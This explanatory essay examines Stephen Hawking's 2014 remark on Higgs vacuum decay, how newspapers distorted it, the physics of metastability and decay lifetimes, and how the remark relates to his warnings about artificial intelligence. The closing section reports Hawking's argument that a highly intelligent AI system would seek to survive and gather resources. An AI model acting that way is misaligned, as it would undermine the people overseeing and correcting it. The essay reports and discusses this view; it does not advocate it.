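# Stephen Hawking's 2014 remark on Higgs vacuum decay and the problem of publicizing remote catastrophes

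## What Hawking wrote, how it was reported and how physicists replied

In September 2014, newspapers in several countries reported that the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned that the Higgs boson could destroy the universe. Their source was a few sentences in his preface to *Starmus: 50 Years of Man in Space*, a collection of talks by astronauts and astronomers. Hawking was describing a real result of particle physics, and the physicists who responded to the newspapers over the next few days mostly agreed with him but objected to how reporters had presented it.

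Hawking, then 72, was probably the best-known living scientist and was Director of Research at the Centre for Theoretical Cosmology in Cambridge. Starmus' festival biography, *Stephen Hawking*, highlights his theorems with Roger Penrose on singularities, where general relativity breaks down, and his prediction that black holes give off radiation. Live Science's *Stephen Hawking Says 'God Particle' Could Wipe Out the Universe* recalled that he had bet the physicist Gordon Kane $100 that nobody would find the Higgs boson. He lost in 2012, when CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, found it with its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and he complained that the discovery made physics less interesting.

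The Higgs field is present everywhere in space, and its value gives most elementary particles their mass. The Higgs boson is a brief ripple in this field. The Higgs potential is a curve showing the energy stored in empty space at each value of the field. Physicists state both particle energies and the field's value in gigaelectronvolts (GeV), a unit close to the rest energy of one proton.

The field sits in a dip of that curve. If a deeper dip exists elsewhere, ordinary empty space is a metastable vacuum, stable against small disturbances but not in the lowest-energy state. Don Lincoln, in *What Hawking really meant*, compares this to a barstool, which will stand indefinitely unless a hard enough bump tips it into a more stable position on the floor. According to the Standard Model, the tested theory of the known particles and forces other than gravity, whether a deeper dip exists depends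 mainly on the masses of the Higgs boson and of the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle. The measured values point to a metastable vacuum.

Vacuum decay is the change from such a state to one of lower energy. Quantum mechanics allows the field in a tiny region to tunnel through the hill between the two dips. A small bubble of the new vacuum then forms and grows at nearly the speed of light. This is spontaneous decay, which happens by chance. Triggered decay would be the same change set off by a particular event, such as a particle collision. Most newspapers left out this distinction, which caused much of the confusion.

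### The preface

*Starmus* (Bang Universe, 2014), an advance notice for the book, gives the publication date as 9 October 2014 and says the book collects talks from the first Starmus meeting in 2011. So hardly any of the people writing about the preface in early September can have had the book. The public record of the text consists of excerpts in the press, and the longest are in *Hawking* (Leake, 2014), the Sunday Times report that began the story.

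In those excerpts Hawking describes a "worrisome feature" of the Higgs potential, which is that it might become metastable "at energies above" 100 billion GeV. Strictly, "metastable" describes the vacuum rather than the potential, and the figure is an estimate of the instability scale, the field value beyond which the potential turns downward. He then describes the consequence, a "catastrophic vacuum decay" in which a bubble of the true vacuum, the lowest-energy state, spreads outward at light speed. Nearly every newspaper quoted the sentence that follows: "This could happen at any time and we wouldn't see it coming."

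Both halves of that sentence are correct. Spontaneous decay is random, like the decay of a radioactive atom, so the theory doesn't rule out any date. And since the wall of the bubble travels at almost the speed of light, no signal could reach us early enough to be a useful warning. But a reader can't tell from "at any time" how improbable the decay is at any particular time.

Hawking added that an accelerator able to reach 100 billion GeV would be larger than Earth and "unlikely to be funded in the present economic climate". Most reports stopped at this joke, but Leake also reported the argument it introduced. If the potential is metastable, Hawking wrote, that "places important constraints on the evolution of the universe". Since no machine can test this, he thought the best alternative was to study inflation, the burst of expansion just after the Big Bang. Energies then might have been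 high enough to disturb the Higgs field, and the effects of that period might still be detectable as gravitational waves, which are ripples in space. Hawking wrote that these waves "could give us a unique view of the creation of the universe".

On this reading, the line about the accelerator explains why physicists must look to the sky for evidence. Without the passage on inflation, the line seemed to be about safety, as though the universe were safe only because the machine was too expensive to build.

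### From the Sunday Times to the tabloids

Leake's report appeared on Sunday 7 September, the day Hawking was due to sail for Tenerife, where he would give two talks at the second Starmus festival later that month. The report was fairly careful, stating near the top that Hawking considered the disaster "very unlikely" and that the possibility excited physicists because it suggested a new realm of physics. It ended with John Ellis, a theorist at CERN, who agreed that the Higgs could become unstable at very high energies but added, "This is not an issue of risk." Ellis said that the discovery of the boson had not caused the problem and that collisions at the LHC had far too little energy to trigger it. Leake also anticipated the reaction, writing that other scientists might be unhappy for fear that Hawking's comments would alarm the taxpayers who fund their experiments.

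But the headline was "God particle could destroy Universe", and the opening sentence named the Higgs boson as the possible destroyer. That substitution was in the story from the first morning and did not originate with the tabloids.

From there the story spread largely second-hand. HuffPost's *Hawking Says Higgs Boson Could Destroy The Universe* (2014) credited the Daily Express. So did the Press Trust of India news agency, whose text Bangalore Mirror ran the next day as *'God particle' could destroy the universe* (2014). The Daily Mail (2014) credited the Sunday Times, and the Mail's article reappeared almost word for word in Millennium Post's *Finding the God particle could destroy the universe* (2014), under the byline "Agencies". IBTimes' *God Particle Could Destroy Universe, Warns Stephen Hawking* named only the book.

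Two misprints help to trace the copying, much as shared errors help editors of old manuscripts.

| Report | Newspaper credited | State of the potential | What the universe undergoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leake (Sunday Times) | none; quotes the preface | metastable | vacuum decay |
| HuffPost | Daily Express | megastable | vacuum decay |
| Bangalore Mirror (Press Trust of India) | Daily Express website | megastable | vacuum decay |
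| Daily Mail | Sunday Times | megastable | "vacuum delay" in the reporter's sentence, "vacuum decay" in the quotation |
| Millennium Post | Sunday Times | megastable | as in the Mail |
| IBTimes | none | megastable | vacuum decay |

"Megastable" is not a term in physics, and to a lay reader it suggests the reverse of what Hawking meant. It probably entered the coverage through the Express, since HuffPost and the Press Trust of India both credit that paper and print the word. This is not proof, because the Mail has the misprint too, and it shares with the Indian agency a description of the boson as the thing that "gives shape and size to everything that exists", which Leake did not write. Either the Express or the Mail copied the other, or both drew on a third text. "Vacuum delay" seems to have originated with the Mail. By 8 September it had reached South Africa, where Sowetan's *God particle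 could wipe out the universe* (2014) printed it beside a correct "metastable", so someone had already combined different versions. It is hard to believe that each outlet that printed "megastable" separately misread Leake's article, so most of them must have been copying other reports of it.

The headline "Finding the 'God' particle could destroy the universe, warns Stephen Hawking" went further than the rest. It was very probably the Mail's, since it survives in a 2014 blog post, *Hawking Warns About the Higgs*, above sentences that match the Mail's, and Millennium Post put nearly the same words over its copy of the Mail's article. That article quoted Ellis saying the opposite. The blogger wondered whether the true threshold was much lower and whether CERN was hiding what it had found.

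Replacing the Higgs field with the Higgs boson was more misleading than it might seem, because it made physicists seem a possible cause of the catastrophe. The field has been everywhere since the early universe, while physicists make bosons at CERN. The Mail wrote that the catastrophe would follow if scientists put the particle "under extreme stress", and HuffPost described scientists accelerating the Higgs to incredibly high energies. Benson (2014), in *God Particle could destroy universe, according to Hawking*, wrote for the agency UPI that directing enough energy at the particle could destroy the universe. Hawking's "at any time", however, applies to spontaneous decay, which requires no human action.

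The same confusion undermined the reports' reassurances. IBTimes called the event extremely unlikely because scientists "do not yet have" a large enough accelerator, and the Mail called it very unlikely "for the time being". Readers correctly concluded that the event was unlikely, but the reason they were given was wrong and falsely implied that the danger grows with every new machine. Spontaneous decay is not worth worrying about because the expected wait is so long, which none of these reports mentioned.

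Other changes made a remote possibility sound close. *Hawking* (2014), a jokey version on the British technology site The Register, put readers "on the verge of imminent apocalypse". Leake had written that the knowledge to be gained was too great to be ignored, but the Press Trust of India wrote that the danger was "too great to be ignored". Gospel Herald's *Stephen Hawking Says 'God Particle' Higgs Boson May End Universe* added a black hole that Hawking had not mentioned.

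Most outlets included the caveats but put them further down the page, below an alarming headline. HuffPost, however, told readers not to worry in its headline, and The Register did so directly underneath. The Mail and The Week's *Stephen Hawking* both kept Ellis's narrow point that the LHC could not trigger the instability, but dropped his general point that this was not a question of risk at all.

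### The physicists' replies

Ellis had in effect replied before the story spread. Others followed within days and agreed with Hawking on the physics. "Everything Hawking says is true," the astrophysicist Katie Mack told the World Science Festival, which pointed out in its article that Hawking had written "Higgs potential" and not "Higgs boson". Mack said she had been trying to defend "the poor little Higgs boson". Lincoln, a physicist at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, called the headlines a "jaw-dropping misrepresentation of science" with "a kernel of truth and a barrel full of hysteria". The astronomer Alan Duffy said in Swinburne University of Technology's *Higgs will not destroy the Universe* that Hawking almost certainly had not meant that the event would occur. Even that statement opened with the news that Hawking had claimed the Higgs boson might destroy the universe.

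The fullest defence of Hawking's conduct appeared on the physics blog 4gravitons, in the post *No, Hawking didn't say that a particle collider could destroy the universe*, which described the preface as "standard science popularization". The blogger argued that physics writers often bring up vacuum decay because it conveys the scale of the subject, and blamed the press for habitually interpreting Hawking "in the most ridiculous way possible".

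Several physicists also explained that experiments had not changed the odds of vacuum decay. If the vacuum is metastable, Lincoln wrote, it has been so since the universe began, and finding the Higgs boson only made physicists aware of it. Mack and Duffy added that the early universe had passed through far more violent conditions without collapsing.

Matt Strassler, a theoretical physicist, criticized the claim itself more sharply on his blog. The calculation assumes that no undiscovered particle or force affects the Higgs field. He saw no reason to accept this, because it supposes that present knowledge is complete, which it has never been. If the assumption is even slightly wrong, decay might be much more likely than the calculation suggests, much less likely, or impossible. He reserved the word "scare-mongering" for anyone who announces that the universe is metastable without stating the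 assumptions.

The replies gave very different estimates of how long vacuum decay would take. Lincoln and Duffy spoke of trillions of years. The 4gravitons blogger expected nothing until the universe was many times its present age. Strassler offered trillions, trillions of trillions, or trillions of trillions of trillions, "or more. Likely more", and said that nobody knows. Joseph Lykken, a Fermilab theorist quoted by Live Science, put it at 10^100 years. A trillion is 10^12, so the published figures differed by a factor of up to 10^88. Some of that gap is real uncertainty in the calculation, and some is presumably rounding for a lay audience, who need no figure beyond "trillions" because the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable within about five billion years. A reader comparing two of these articles could not have told how much of the difference was due to each.

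Some commentators blamed Hawking himself. The blog post *Is Stephen Hawking Serious About the 'God Particle' Destroying the Universe?* (2014) accused him of always finding a new way to frighten people. ZME Science wrote of his "audacious, panic-inflicting claims", and Fox News' *Stephen Hawking* (2015), a summary by the news digest Newser, mentioned a "penchant for drama" and scientists' long-standing complaints that he hyped the facts. A reader commenting under the 4gravitons post suspected that Hawking enjoyed the effect, writing that "he certainly doesn't try very hard to avoid it."

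Part of this criticism rests on inaccurate reports of what Hawking wrote. The first of those blog posts attributes to his preface the idea that accelerating the boson could make space and time collapse, but that is a reporter's paraphrase and appears in none of the quoted sentences. The rest of the criticism is harder to dismiss. "Worrisome", "catastrophic" and "at any time" are Hawking's own words, and the excerpts don't give the vacuum's expected lifetime. (Leake says that Hawking stressed how unlikely the event was, so the preface may contain such a sentence, but Leake did not quote one.) Lincoln, defending Hawking, says he is paraphrasing him "just a little", but he adds the top quark and the measured masses, neither of which is in the quoted passage, so he is defending a more careful statement than the one in print. If Hawking had mentioned the expected wait, most of the headlines would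 have been much harder to write.

### The same result in February 2013

The idea was decades old by then. In 1982 Michael Turner and Frank Wilczek had pointed out in *Nature* that a bubble of true vacuum might form somewhere "without warning" and "move outwards at the speed of light", which is very close to Hawking's wording. The idea had also been in the news nineteen months earlier, on 18 February 2013, when Lykken told reporters at a scientific meeting in Boston that a straightforward calculation with the newly measured Higgs mass gave "bad news". Klotz (2013) reported for Reuters, in *Subatomic calculations indicate finite lifespan for universe*, that he expected a catastrophe "many tens of billions of years from now", much sooner than he estimated in 2014.

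Even without a famous name attached, the story attracted talk of doom and blame for the Higgs boson. Some headlines were sober, such as BBC News' *Cosmos may be 'inherently unstable'*, but CBS News' *Higgs boson may spell doom for the universe* and Gizmodo's *An 'alternative universe' will eventually destroy ours, says Higgs researcher* would have fitted easily into September 2014. The Conversation's *Could the Higgs mass determine the end of the universe?* described a "furore" in the media. After readers of a Philadelphia science column asked for an explanation, WHYY's *Physicist says expanding bubbles of boring space may destroy universe. Higgs explains* gave one, in which the Nobel laureate David Gross called the idea "amusing", plausible and very provisional.

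Unlike the coverage of Hawking's remark, the 2013 reports from Reuters, the BBC and CBS do not mention a collider as a trigger. Hawking mentioned an accelerator, but Lykken's reported remarks do not. Lykken also gave a date, unlike Hawking, and was in the room to take questions. When two readers of New Hampshire Public Radio's *If Higgs Boson Calculations Are Right, A Catastrophic 'Bubble' Could End Universe* (2013) raised the size of the universe, a reporter went back to him. He replied that "in principle it could happen tomorrow", but most likely in a very distant galaxy, which would leave billions of years before the bubble arrived. Hawking's "at any time" lacked that qualification. Because the two episodes differ in so many respects, comparing them cannot show how much Hawking's fame affected the coverage, and nobody has counted the articles in either.

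A lecture by Lykken himself offers a closer comparison. At the SETI Institute in California on 2 September 2014, five days before the Sunday Times report, he put the wait at 10^100 years and added that a bubble might already be on its way. His remarks were at least as quotable as the preface, but Live Science used them as supporting material in an article with Hawking's name in the headline. This is only one case, but it suggests that Hawking's fame had more effect on whether an old result became news that week than on how alarming the news sounded.

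## Whether the vacuum can decay, when, and whether anything could set it off

The headlines of September 2014 conflated three questions: whether the vacuum is metastable, how long a metastable vacuum would last, and whether some event could end it early. Physicists answer them with different evidence and very different degrees of confidence.

### Whether the vacuum is metastable

The answer turns on the Higgs self-coupling, written λ (lambda), which measures how strongly the Higgs field interacts with itself. At field values far above the present one of 246 GeV, the Higgs potential is very nearly

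V(h) ≈ λ(h) h^4 / 4,

where h is the value of the field. Since h^4 is always positive, the sign of λ decides whether the curve climbs or falls. And λ is not a constant. It changes slowly with the scale at which one evaluates it, starting from about 0.13 at ordinary energies. If it stays positive all the way up, no deeper dip exists. If it turns negative, the curve bends over and eventually drops below our vacuum.

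The top quark pushes λ down. In the simplest approximation, which Bednyakov, Fedoruk and Kazakov (2025), in *On the renormalization-group analysis of the SM*, set out before refining it, λ changes with the logarithm of the scale at a rate proportional to

12λ^2 + 6λy^2 − 3y^4,

plus smaller terms from the other forces. Here y is the top quark's coupling to the Higgs field, which is proportional to its mass. With the measured values the three terms come to roughly 0.2, 0.7 and −2.3, so λ falls. Because y enters to the fourth power, a one per cent error in the top mass shifts the largest term by four per cent. The strong nuclear force has an indirect effect. It weakens y at high energies, so a larger strong coupling (the number that gives the strength of that force) favours stability. A heavier Higgs boson would favour it too, but physicists now know that mass to about one part in a thousand,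 and most of the remaining doubt comes from the top mass and the strong coupling.

Bednyakov and colleagues find that λ reaches zero near 0.8 × 10^10 GeV, with an error range from about 3 × 10^9 to 2.4 × 10^10 GeV. This is the instability scale, and Hawking's 100 billion GeV is a somewhat high estimate of it. If the vacuum is metastable, it is metastable now, even in a cold and empty room. Hawking's loose phrase "at energies above" could wrongly suggest that a collision at 100 billion GeV would trigger the decay. The instability scale depends on the choice of gauge, a mathematical convention, so no experiment could measure it directly.

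The measured mass of the top quark is within a few GeV of the boundary between a metastable vacuum and a stable one. In *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model*, Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz (2017) held the other inputs fixed and found that the vacuum is metastable for top masses from 171.18 to 177.68 GeV. The vacuum would be permanently stable if the top quark were lighter than this, and would probably have decayed already if it were heavier. They used a measured mass of 173.1 GeV and excluded stability with 99.3% confidence. Later averages of the measured mass are somewhat lower, closer to the stable range.

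The analyses of 2026 don't agree on how much doubt this leaves. Baer and Barger (2026), in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*, quote a requirement for stability of a top mass below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV and compare it with three determinations:

| Source of the top mass | Value in GeV | Position relative to the stability limit |
|---|---|---|
| Particle Data Group average | 172.1 ± 0.6 | above, within about one standard deviation |
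| CMS, an experiment at the LHC | 170.5 ± 0.8 | below, within about one standard deviation |
| A global fit by Ball and colleagues | 172.81 ± 0.26 | above, by about 2.6 standard deviations |

Taken alone, the CMS value would mean a stable vacuum. But CMS left out some effects of the forces between slow-moving top quarks, and estimated that including them would raise the mass by about 1 GeV, which would put it almost exactly on the limit.

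Lee and Kang (2026), in *Global analysis of a minimally extended scotogenic model*, lean more firmly towards metastability. They cite an earlier analysis in which stability would require a top mass 1.9 standard deviations below the measured value, or 5.1 below if one uses a more precise kind of measurement. Both figures imply the same boundary, near 171.1 GeV. They differ because the first measurement has an error of 0.7 GeV and the second an error of 0.29 GeV. The more precise measurement gives the "Monte Carlo mass", a setting in the computer simulations that physicists compare with collision debris. The stability calculation needs the "pole mass", which has a proper definition in the theory, and Baer and Barger report a difference of 0.6 to 0.9 GeV between the two masses. That is about half the distance to the boundary, so the figure of 5.1 overstates the evidence against stability.

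Bosse, Hiller and colleagues (2026), in *Constraining the real singlet extension of the SM*, use the larger error and conclude that nobody can yet rule out stability. *Emergent Gauge Symmetries in Particle Physics and Cosmology* (2026) is the most favourable to a stable vacuum. It puts the Higgs mass required for stability at only about 125 GeV, practically the measured value. Andreassen and colleagues' formula would require about 127 GeV, even with the lower top mass in the Particle Data Group's average. Metastability is therefore more likely than stability, but it is not established. An electron-positron collider running at the energy where top quarks first appear in pairs could measure the top quark's mass to a few hundredths of a GeV, which would probably settle whether the vacuum is stable.

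But that would settle the question only for the Standard Model. Bosse and colleagues added one undiscovered particle, a relative of the Higgs boson, to the theory and found that a moderate coupling between the two would make the vacuum stable with a margin of five standard deviations. Their result illustrates Strassler's objection that the calculation assumes nothing remains to be found.

### How long a metastable vacuum would last

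A bubble of the new vacuum releases energy in proportion to its volume, but forming its wall takes energy in proportion to its surface area. Small bubbles therefore collapse, and only a bubble above a critical size grows. The probability that tunnelling produces a bubble that large falls exponentially as the barrier gets harder to cross.

For the Higgs potential, the main factor in the decay rate is e^(−S), where S = 8π^2 / (3|λ|) and λ is taken at its most negative value. Andreassen and colleagues find that λ reaches this minimum, about −0.0138, near 3 × 10^17 GeV, far beyond the instability scale. This makes S about 1,900 and the factor about 10^-826. The decay is slow because λ is only slightly negative. Published estimates differ enormously because a ten per cent change in λ alters the rate by about 90 powers of ten.

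Physicists took decades to get from this factor to a lifetime. A potential proportional to h^4 has no natural length scale, so to a first approximation bubbles of every size contribute, and adding them up gives infinity. Physicists usually avoided this by counting only the most likely size. Andreassen and colleagues called this "a bit cavalier" with the fate of the universe at stake, and worked out which quantum corrections make the sum finite. The latest version of their paper, from May 2018, gives a lifetime of 10^161 years and, with 95% confidence, more than 10^65 years.

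They define the lifetime τ as the inverse fourth root of the decay rate per unit of volume and time. They use the fourth root because a bubble can have reached us only from our past light cone, the region of space and time from which something moving at light speed could have arrived by now. That region has three dimensions of space and one of time, so its size grows roughly as t^4, and the chance that a bubble has arrived by time t is roughly (t/τ)^4.

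The universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. With τ = 10^161 years, the chance of a decay in our past is near 10^-603. Andreassen and colleagues, using unrounded numbers and a proper treatment of the expanding universe, get 10^-606. Another century makes the universe older by 7 parts in a billion, and because the chance grows as the fourth power of the age, it rises by about 3 parts in 100 million. The added chance over the next hundred years is therefore of order 10^-611, or of order 10^-227 if τ is at its lower limit of 10^65 years. Both figures are far smaller than 10^-160, the chance of picking one particular atom at random twice in a row from the roughly 10^80 in the observable universe.

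Two later calculations support the same conclusion with different exponents. In *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability*, Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues (2024) found that their predecessors had counted certain fluctuations of the force-carrying fields too many times. Correcting the mistake multiplied the decay rate by a million, but the lifetime still vastly exceeds the age of the universe and gives, in their words, "no occasion for anxiety". Bednyakov and colleagues directly estimated the chance of a decay in our past.

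| Calculation | Chance of a decay in our past so far | Lifetime in years | Range for the lifetime (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreassen and colleagues | 10^-606 | 10^161 | 10^102 to 10^321 |
| Baratella and colleagues | 10^-869 | 10^227 | 10^158 to 10^331 |
| Bednyakov and colleagues | 10^-574 | 10^153 | 10^115 to 10^191 |

The second row is converted from a published decay rate, and the lifetimes in the third row are converted from a published probability. Most of the gap between the first two rows probably comes from the newer and slightly lower top mass that Baratella and colleagues used. By these figures, the "trillions of years" that readers saw in 2014 was at least 50 orders of magnitude too short, while Lykken's 10^100 years falls inside the 95% range.

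Bednyakov and colleagues also repeated their calculation at several levels of precision. The crudest version gives a "probability" of about 10^103, which is meaningless as a probability and implies that the vacuum should have decayed long ago. The next level gives 10^-219, and the one after that 10^-574. Adding the next corrections that theorists have worked out leaves the figure at 10^-574, so the method seems to be converging. But the earlier results changed so much from one level to the next that none of these exponents should be taken literally.

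A more serious reservation concerns unknown effects near the Planck scale, the enormous energy at which gravity becomes important for particles. *Lifetime of the electroweak vacuum and sensitivity to Planck scale physics*, by Branchina, Messina and Sher, argues that these effects could change the lifetime so much that no firm conclusion is possible without knowing them. Andreassen and colleagues agree that new physics at any energy, however high, might open an easier route for tunnelling, and they see "no sensible way" to put a lower bound on the lifetime once one allows for it. Their limit of 10^65 years therefore applies only within the Standard Model. A realistic probability of decay has to account for the chance that the theory is wrong, and compared with that chance, 10^-611 and 10^-227 are both effectively zero.

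### Whether anything could trigger a decay

In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked in *Nature* whether a particle accelerator might set off vacuum decay. For evidence they looked to cosmic rays, particles that reach enormous energies in space and occasionally collide with each other. They estimated that some 10^5 such collisions at 10^11 GeV or more had taken place in our past light cone, and the vacuum has not decayed. Hawking named the same energy, 10^11 GeV, in the preface.

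Their estimate is for collisions between two cosmic rays in space. A cosmic ray that hits the atmosphere strikes a particle almost at rest, so most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The most energetic rays recorded had about 2 × 10^11 GeV. If such a ray is a proton, its collision with a proton in the air is equivalent to only about 600,000 GeV in a collider, which is still more than forty times what the LHC can reach.

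An obvious objection is that our existence alone can't show that those collisions are safe. If one had destroyed the vacuum, nobody would be here to notice, so observers find themselves in a surviving region however rare survival is. Astronomers can't look for bubbles elsewhere either, because a bubble gives no useful warning.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom replied to this in *Nature* in 2005 by using the date of Earth's formation, rather than its survival, as evidence. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe was likely to have struck. Earth formed roughly nine billion years after the Big Bang, when planets had already been forming elsewhere for billions of years. Given the estimated ages of habitable planets, such a late date would be unlikely if catastrophes were frequent. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such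 catastrophes strike a given place less often than about once in a billion years.

That is less than one chance in ten million per century, a far weaker limit than 10^-611. But it does not depend on the Standard Model, so it would hold even if every calculation of λ were mistaken. It covers both spontaneous decay and decay triggered by cosmic rays. It does require that we are fairly typical observers and that astronomers have the history of planet formation roughly right.

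*Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia 2023), by contrast, relies on the Standard Model and not on the fact that we have survived. It calculates what it would take to force the Higgs field over the barrier. If the top of the barrier is at 10^10 GeV, the smallest sufficient disturbance contains about 500 joules, or 3 × 10^12 GeV, which is some thirty times the energy in the preface. A 100-watt bulb uses 500 joules in five seconds, but here all of it must fit into a region billions of times smaller than a proton.

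To trigger decay, a collision between two particles would have to arrange its energy into a smooth lump in the Higgs field, made of about a thousand Higgs quanta (the smallest units of a ripple in the field) lying on top of one another. The chance of this is of order e^(−1000), about as small as for spontaneous tunnelling. Raising the energy helps little, because the improbability of turning two particles into a thousand cancels what the field gains by starting higher up the barrier. Some theorists had suggested that the production of Higgs bosons might grow explosively at high energies, but Strumia reviews this idea, known as "Higgsplosion", and finds that it fails for the numbers that matter here.

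Strumia also argues that Hut and Rees, and the later collider safety reports that used the same method, undercounted natural collisions by treating cosmic rays as spread evenly through space. If the rays come from compact sources such as strongly magnetic neutron stars, they are concentrated there, and the number of collisions could be larger by a factor of a million to 10^59. Even on the most generous assumptions, the total stays below about 10^69, far too few to make decay likely when each collision has a chance of e^(−1000), or roughly 10^-434, of triggering it.

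The line about an accelerator larger than Earth was true but understated the size. The LHC is 27 km round and was designed to collide protons at 14,000 GeV. Reaching 10^11 GeV with the same magnets would take a ring about 7 million times longer, or 190 million km. That is nearly 5,000 times Earth's circumference, and the ring would fit around the Sun at about half the distance of Mercury. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores the energy that protons radiate as they go round a bend, which rises steeply with their speed. Even if the machine were built, colliding two beams in it would almost certainly not make the vacuum decay. According to Strumia, crossing a thousand beams of protons wouldn't trigger decay either, because the debris would form a hot plasma, and heat makes the barrier higher. Triggering it would take about a thousand Higgs bosons converging on a point with almost nothing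 else around them.

The effect of heat also explains how the vacuum could have survived the hot early universe, and Mack and Duffy had cited that survival as reassurance. How it survived inflation is less clear. Fluctuations during that period might have carried the Higgs field over the barrier, depending on how inflation worked and how the field interacts with gravity, both of which are unknown. Hawking had gone on to recommend this subject in the preface.

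Theorists still disagree about another possible trigger, tiny black holes left over from the Big Bang, which nobody has ever detected. A black hole gets hotter as it shrinks, according to Hawking's theory, and at a mass of about a kilogram it would be hot enough to disturb the Higgs field at the instability scale. Some calculations suggest that such a black hole would quickly seed a bubble. Strumia thinks the decay would remain exponentially slow, for much the same reason as in a hot plasma.

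## The remark beside Hawking's warnings about artificial intelligence

Many reporters who wrote about the Higgs in September 2014 reminded readers that Hawking had warned of other catastrophes before. They most often mentioned aliens and artificial intelligence (AI).

### What Hawking said about AI

The AI warning they had in mind came from an article in *The Independent* in May 2014, which Hawking signed with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Only Hawking's name appeared in the headline. The four wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They argued that no physical law prevents a machine from out-computing the brain, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design. They complained that hardly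 anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was studying the problem. Marie-France Moss (2014), in a notice on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty, accurately described the article as a call for more research.

Hawking made his best-known remark about AI on 2 December 2014, three months after the Higgs headlines. He told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution held humans back. He was answering a question about an upgrade to the software he used to communicate. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to remain in charge "for a decently long time" but could not rule out that they would be "conceivably destroyed".

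In January 2015 Hawking signed a much milder statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). This open letter recommends research to make sure AI systems "do what we want them to do" and does not mention extinction. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories, and thousands of others signed later.

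From then on he mostly repeated the position of May 2014. He gave his reasons most fully that October in answers to Reddit users, which Tegmark (2015) republished in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking wrote, comparing humanity to ants whose hill is on the site of a hydroelectric scheme. Following the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, he expected a very intelligent system to try to survive and gather resources, since both would help it achieve almost any goal. He told a student not to trust anyone who claimed to know when human-level AI would arrive. He also agreed with a teacher that the media "often misrepresent what is actually said".

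At the opening of a Cambridge research centre in October 2016, Hawking said that powerful AI would turn out to be the best thing that had ever happened to humanity, or else the worst. According to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he added that he was glad someone had listened to the 2014 call for research. Fortune (2017) reported that he repeated the prediction in Lisbon a year later and said that nobody knew which it would be. *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* came out in October 2018, seven months after his death, and The Washington Times (2018) quoted its line about competence. The reviewer Michael Brooks, quoted in Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018), found the book's remarks on AI, which Hawking had been making for four years, "curiously prosaic".

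### The lists of dooms

Hawking had not yet given the BBC interview when the Higgs story broke, but the press was already listing AI among the catastrophes he had warned about. Gokey wrote in *Stephen Hawking says we could destroy the universe* (Digital Trends) that Hawking had warned of AI and aliens "but now" feared the Higgs boson, and concluded that Hawking thought science might be getting out of hand. The Mary Sue's *Stephen Hawking Warns “God” Particle Could Kill Us All* listed his warnings about aliens (2010) and a thousand-year limit on human survival on Earth (2013), along with the *Independent* article on AI. ZME Science gave much the same list.

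One columnist, almost certainly Chris Matyszczyk of the technology site CNET, wrote that Hawking seemed to have turned into the man with the sandwich board announcing that the end is nigh. The column then moved on to aliens and AI. It also joked that the Higgs catastrophe was less likely than the New York Jets winning the next Super Bowl, a line that Chuck Bednar, writing for the science site redOrbit, credits to Matyszczyk. Knight, in *Stephen Hawking Expresses Concern Over Higgs Boson*, used a similar figure, a New Yorker holding up a sign about the end of the world, but then told readers that they could relax about the Higgs and would have to worry about aliens and AI instead.

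### Whether the Higgs remark discredits the AI warning

Most readers of such lists were more likely to draw the opposite conclusion from Knight's. None of these reporters spelled it out, but it would go like this:

1. Hawking warned the public about the Higgs.
2. That warning was empty.
3. People who issue empty warnings deserve less attention when they warn again.
4. So Hawking's warning about AI deserves less attention.

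The preface is only partly a warning. Hawking used the words "worrisome" and "catastrophic", but he didn't ask anyone to act, and he went on to treat the possibility of vacuum decay as a reason to study inflation. His statements on AI, by contrast, usually came with a request for research.

Hawking's remark was empty only in the sense that nobody could act on it. That is a fault in a public warning, but it doesn't show poor judgement about the facts. The physics was sound, though metastability is still not established. His claim also hasn't failed a test since. The villagers stop believing the boy who cried wolf because no wolf comes, but the calculation behind Hawking's preface predicts that nothing will happen for an immense time.

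The third premise is reasonable only if the two claims are alike. In the preface Hawking was passing on a published result from his own field, while with AI he was judging where other people's technology might lead. A habit of exaggeration could affect both claims, but a critic could find better evidence of that habit than the Higgs remark. According to BGR's *5 Ways Stephen Hawking Predicted The End Of The World Would Happen*, some scientists call his description of a future Earth with a climate like that of Venus, at over 400 degrees Fahrenheit, hyperbole. His deadlines for humanity also changed. In *Hawking Says God Not Needed to Kick-Start Big Bang; World Freaks Out*, Moseman (2010) describes him as worried about the next couple of centuries, not the next thousand years.

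Even if all the premises were true, the conclusion would be weaker than it sounds. Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% before hearing from Hawking, and thinks he is three times as likely to raise the alarm if the danger is real as if it isn't. Hearing his warning should raise that estimate to about 14%. If the reader later decides that Hawking would have raised the alarm in either case, the estimate should return to 5% but go no lower, because an unreliable alarm is not evidence of safety.

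The argument is more convincing as a description of how audiences behave. People have limited time for catastrophes and can't check each one, and a list gives every item the same weight. A reader who learns that one of them is expected in 10^100 years may reasonably doubt the rest. Hawking's fame made this worse because it brought him coverage whatever he said. Moseman reported that the physicist Sean Carroll joked in 2010 that Hawking could get massive media attention by saying "ice cream is delicious".

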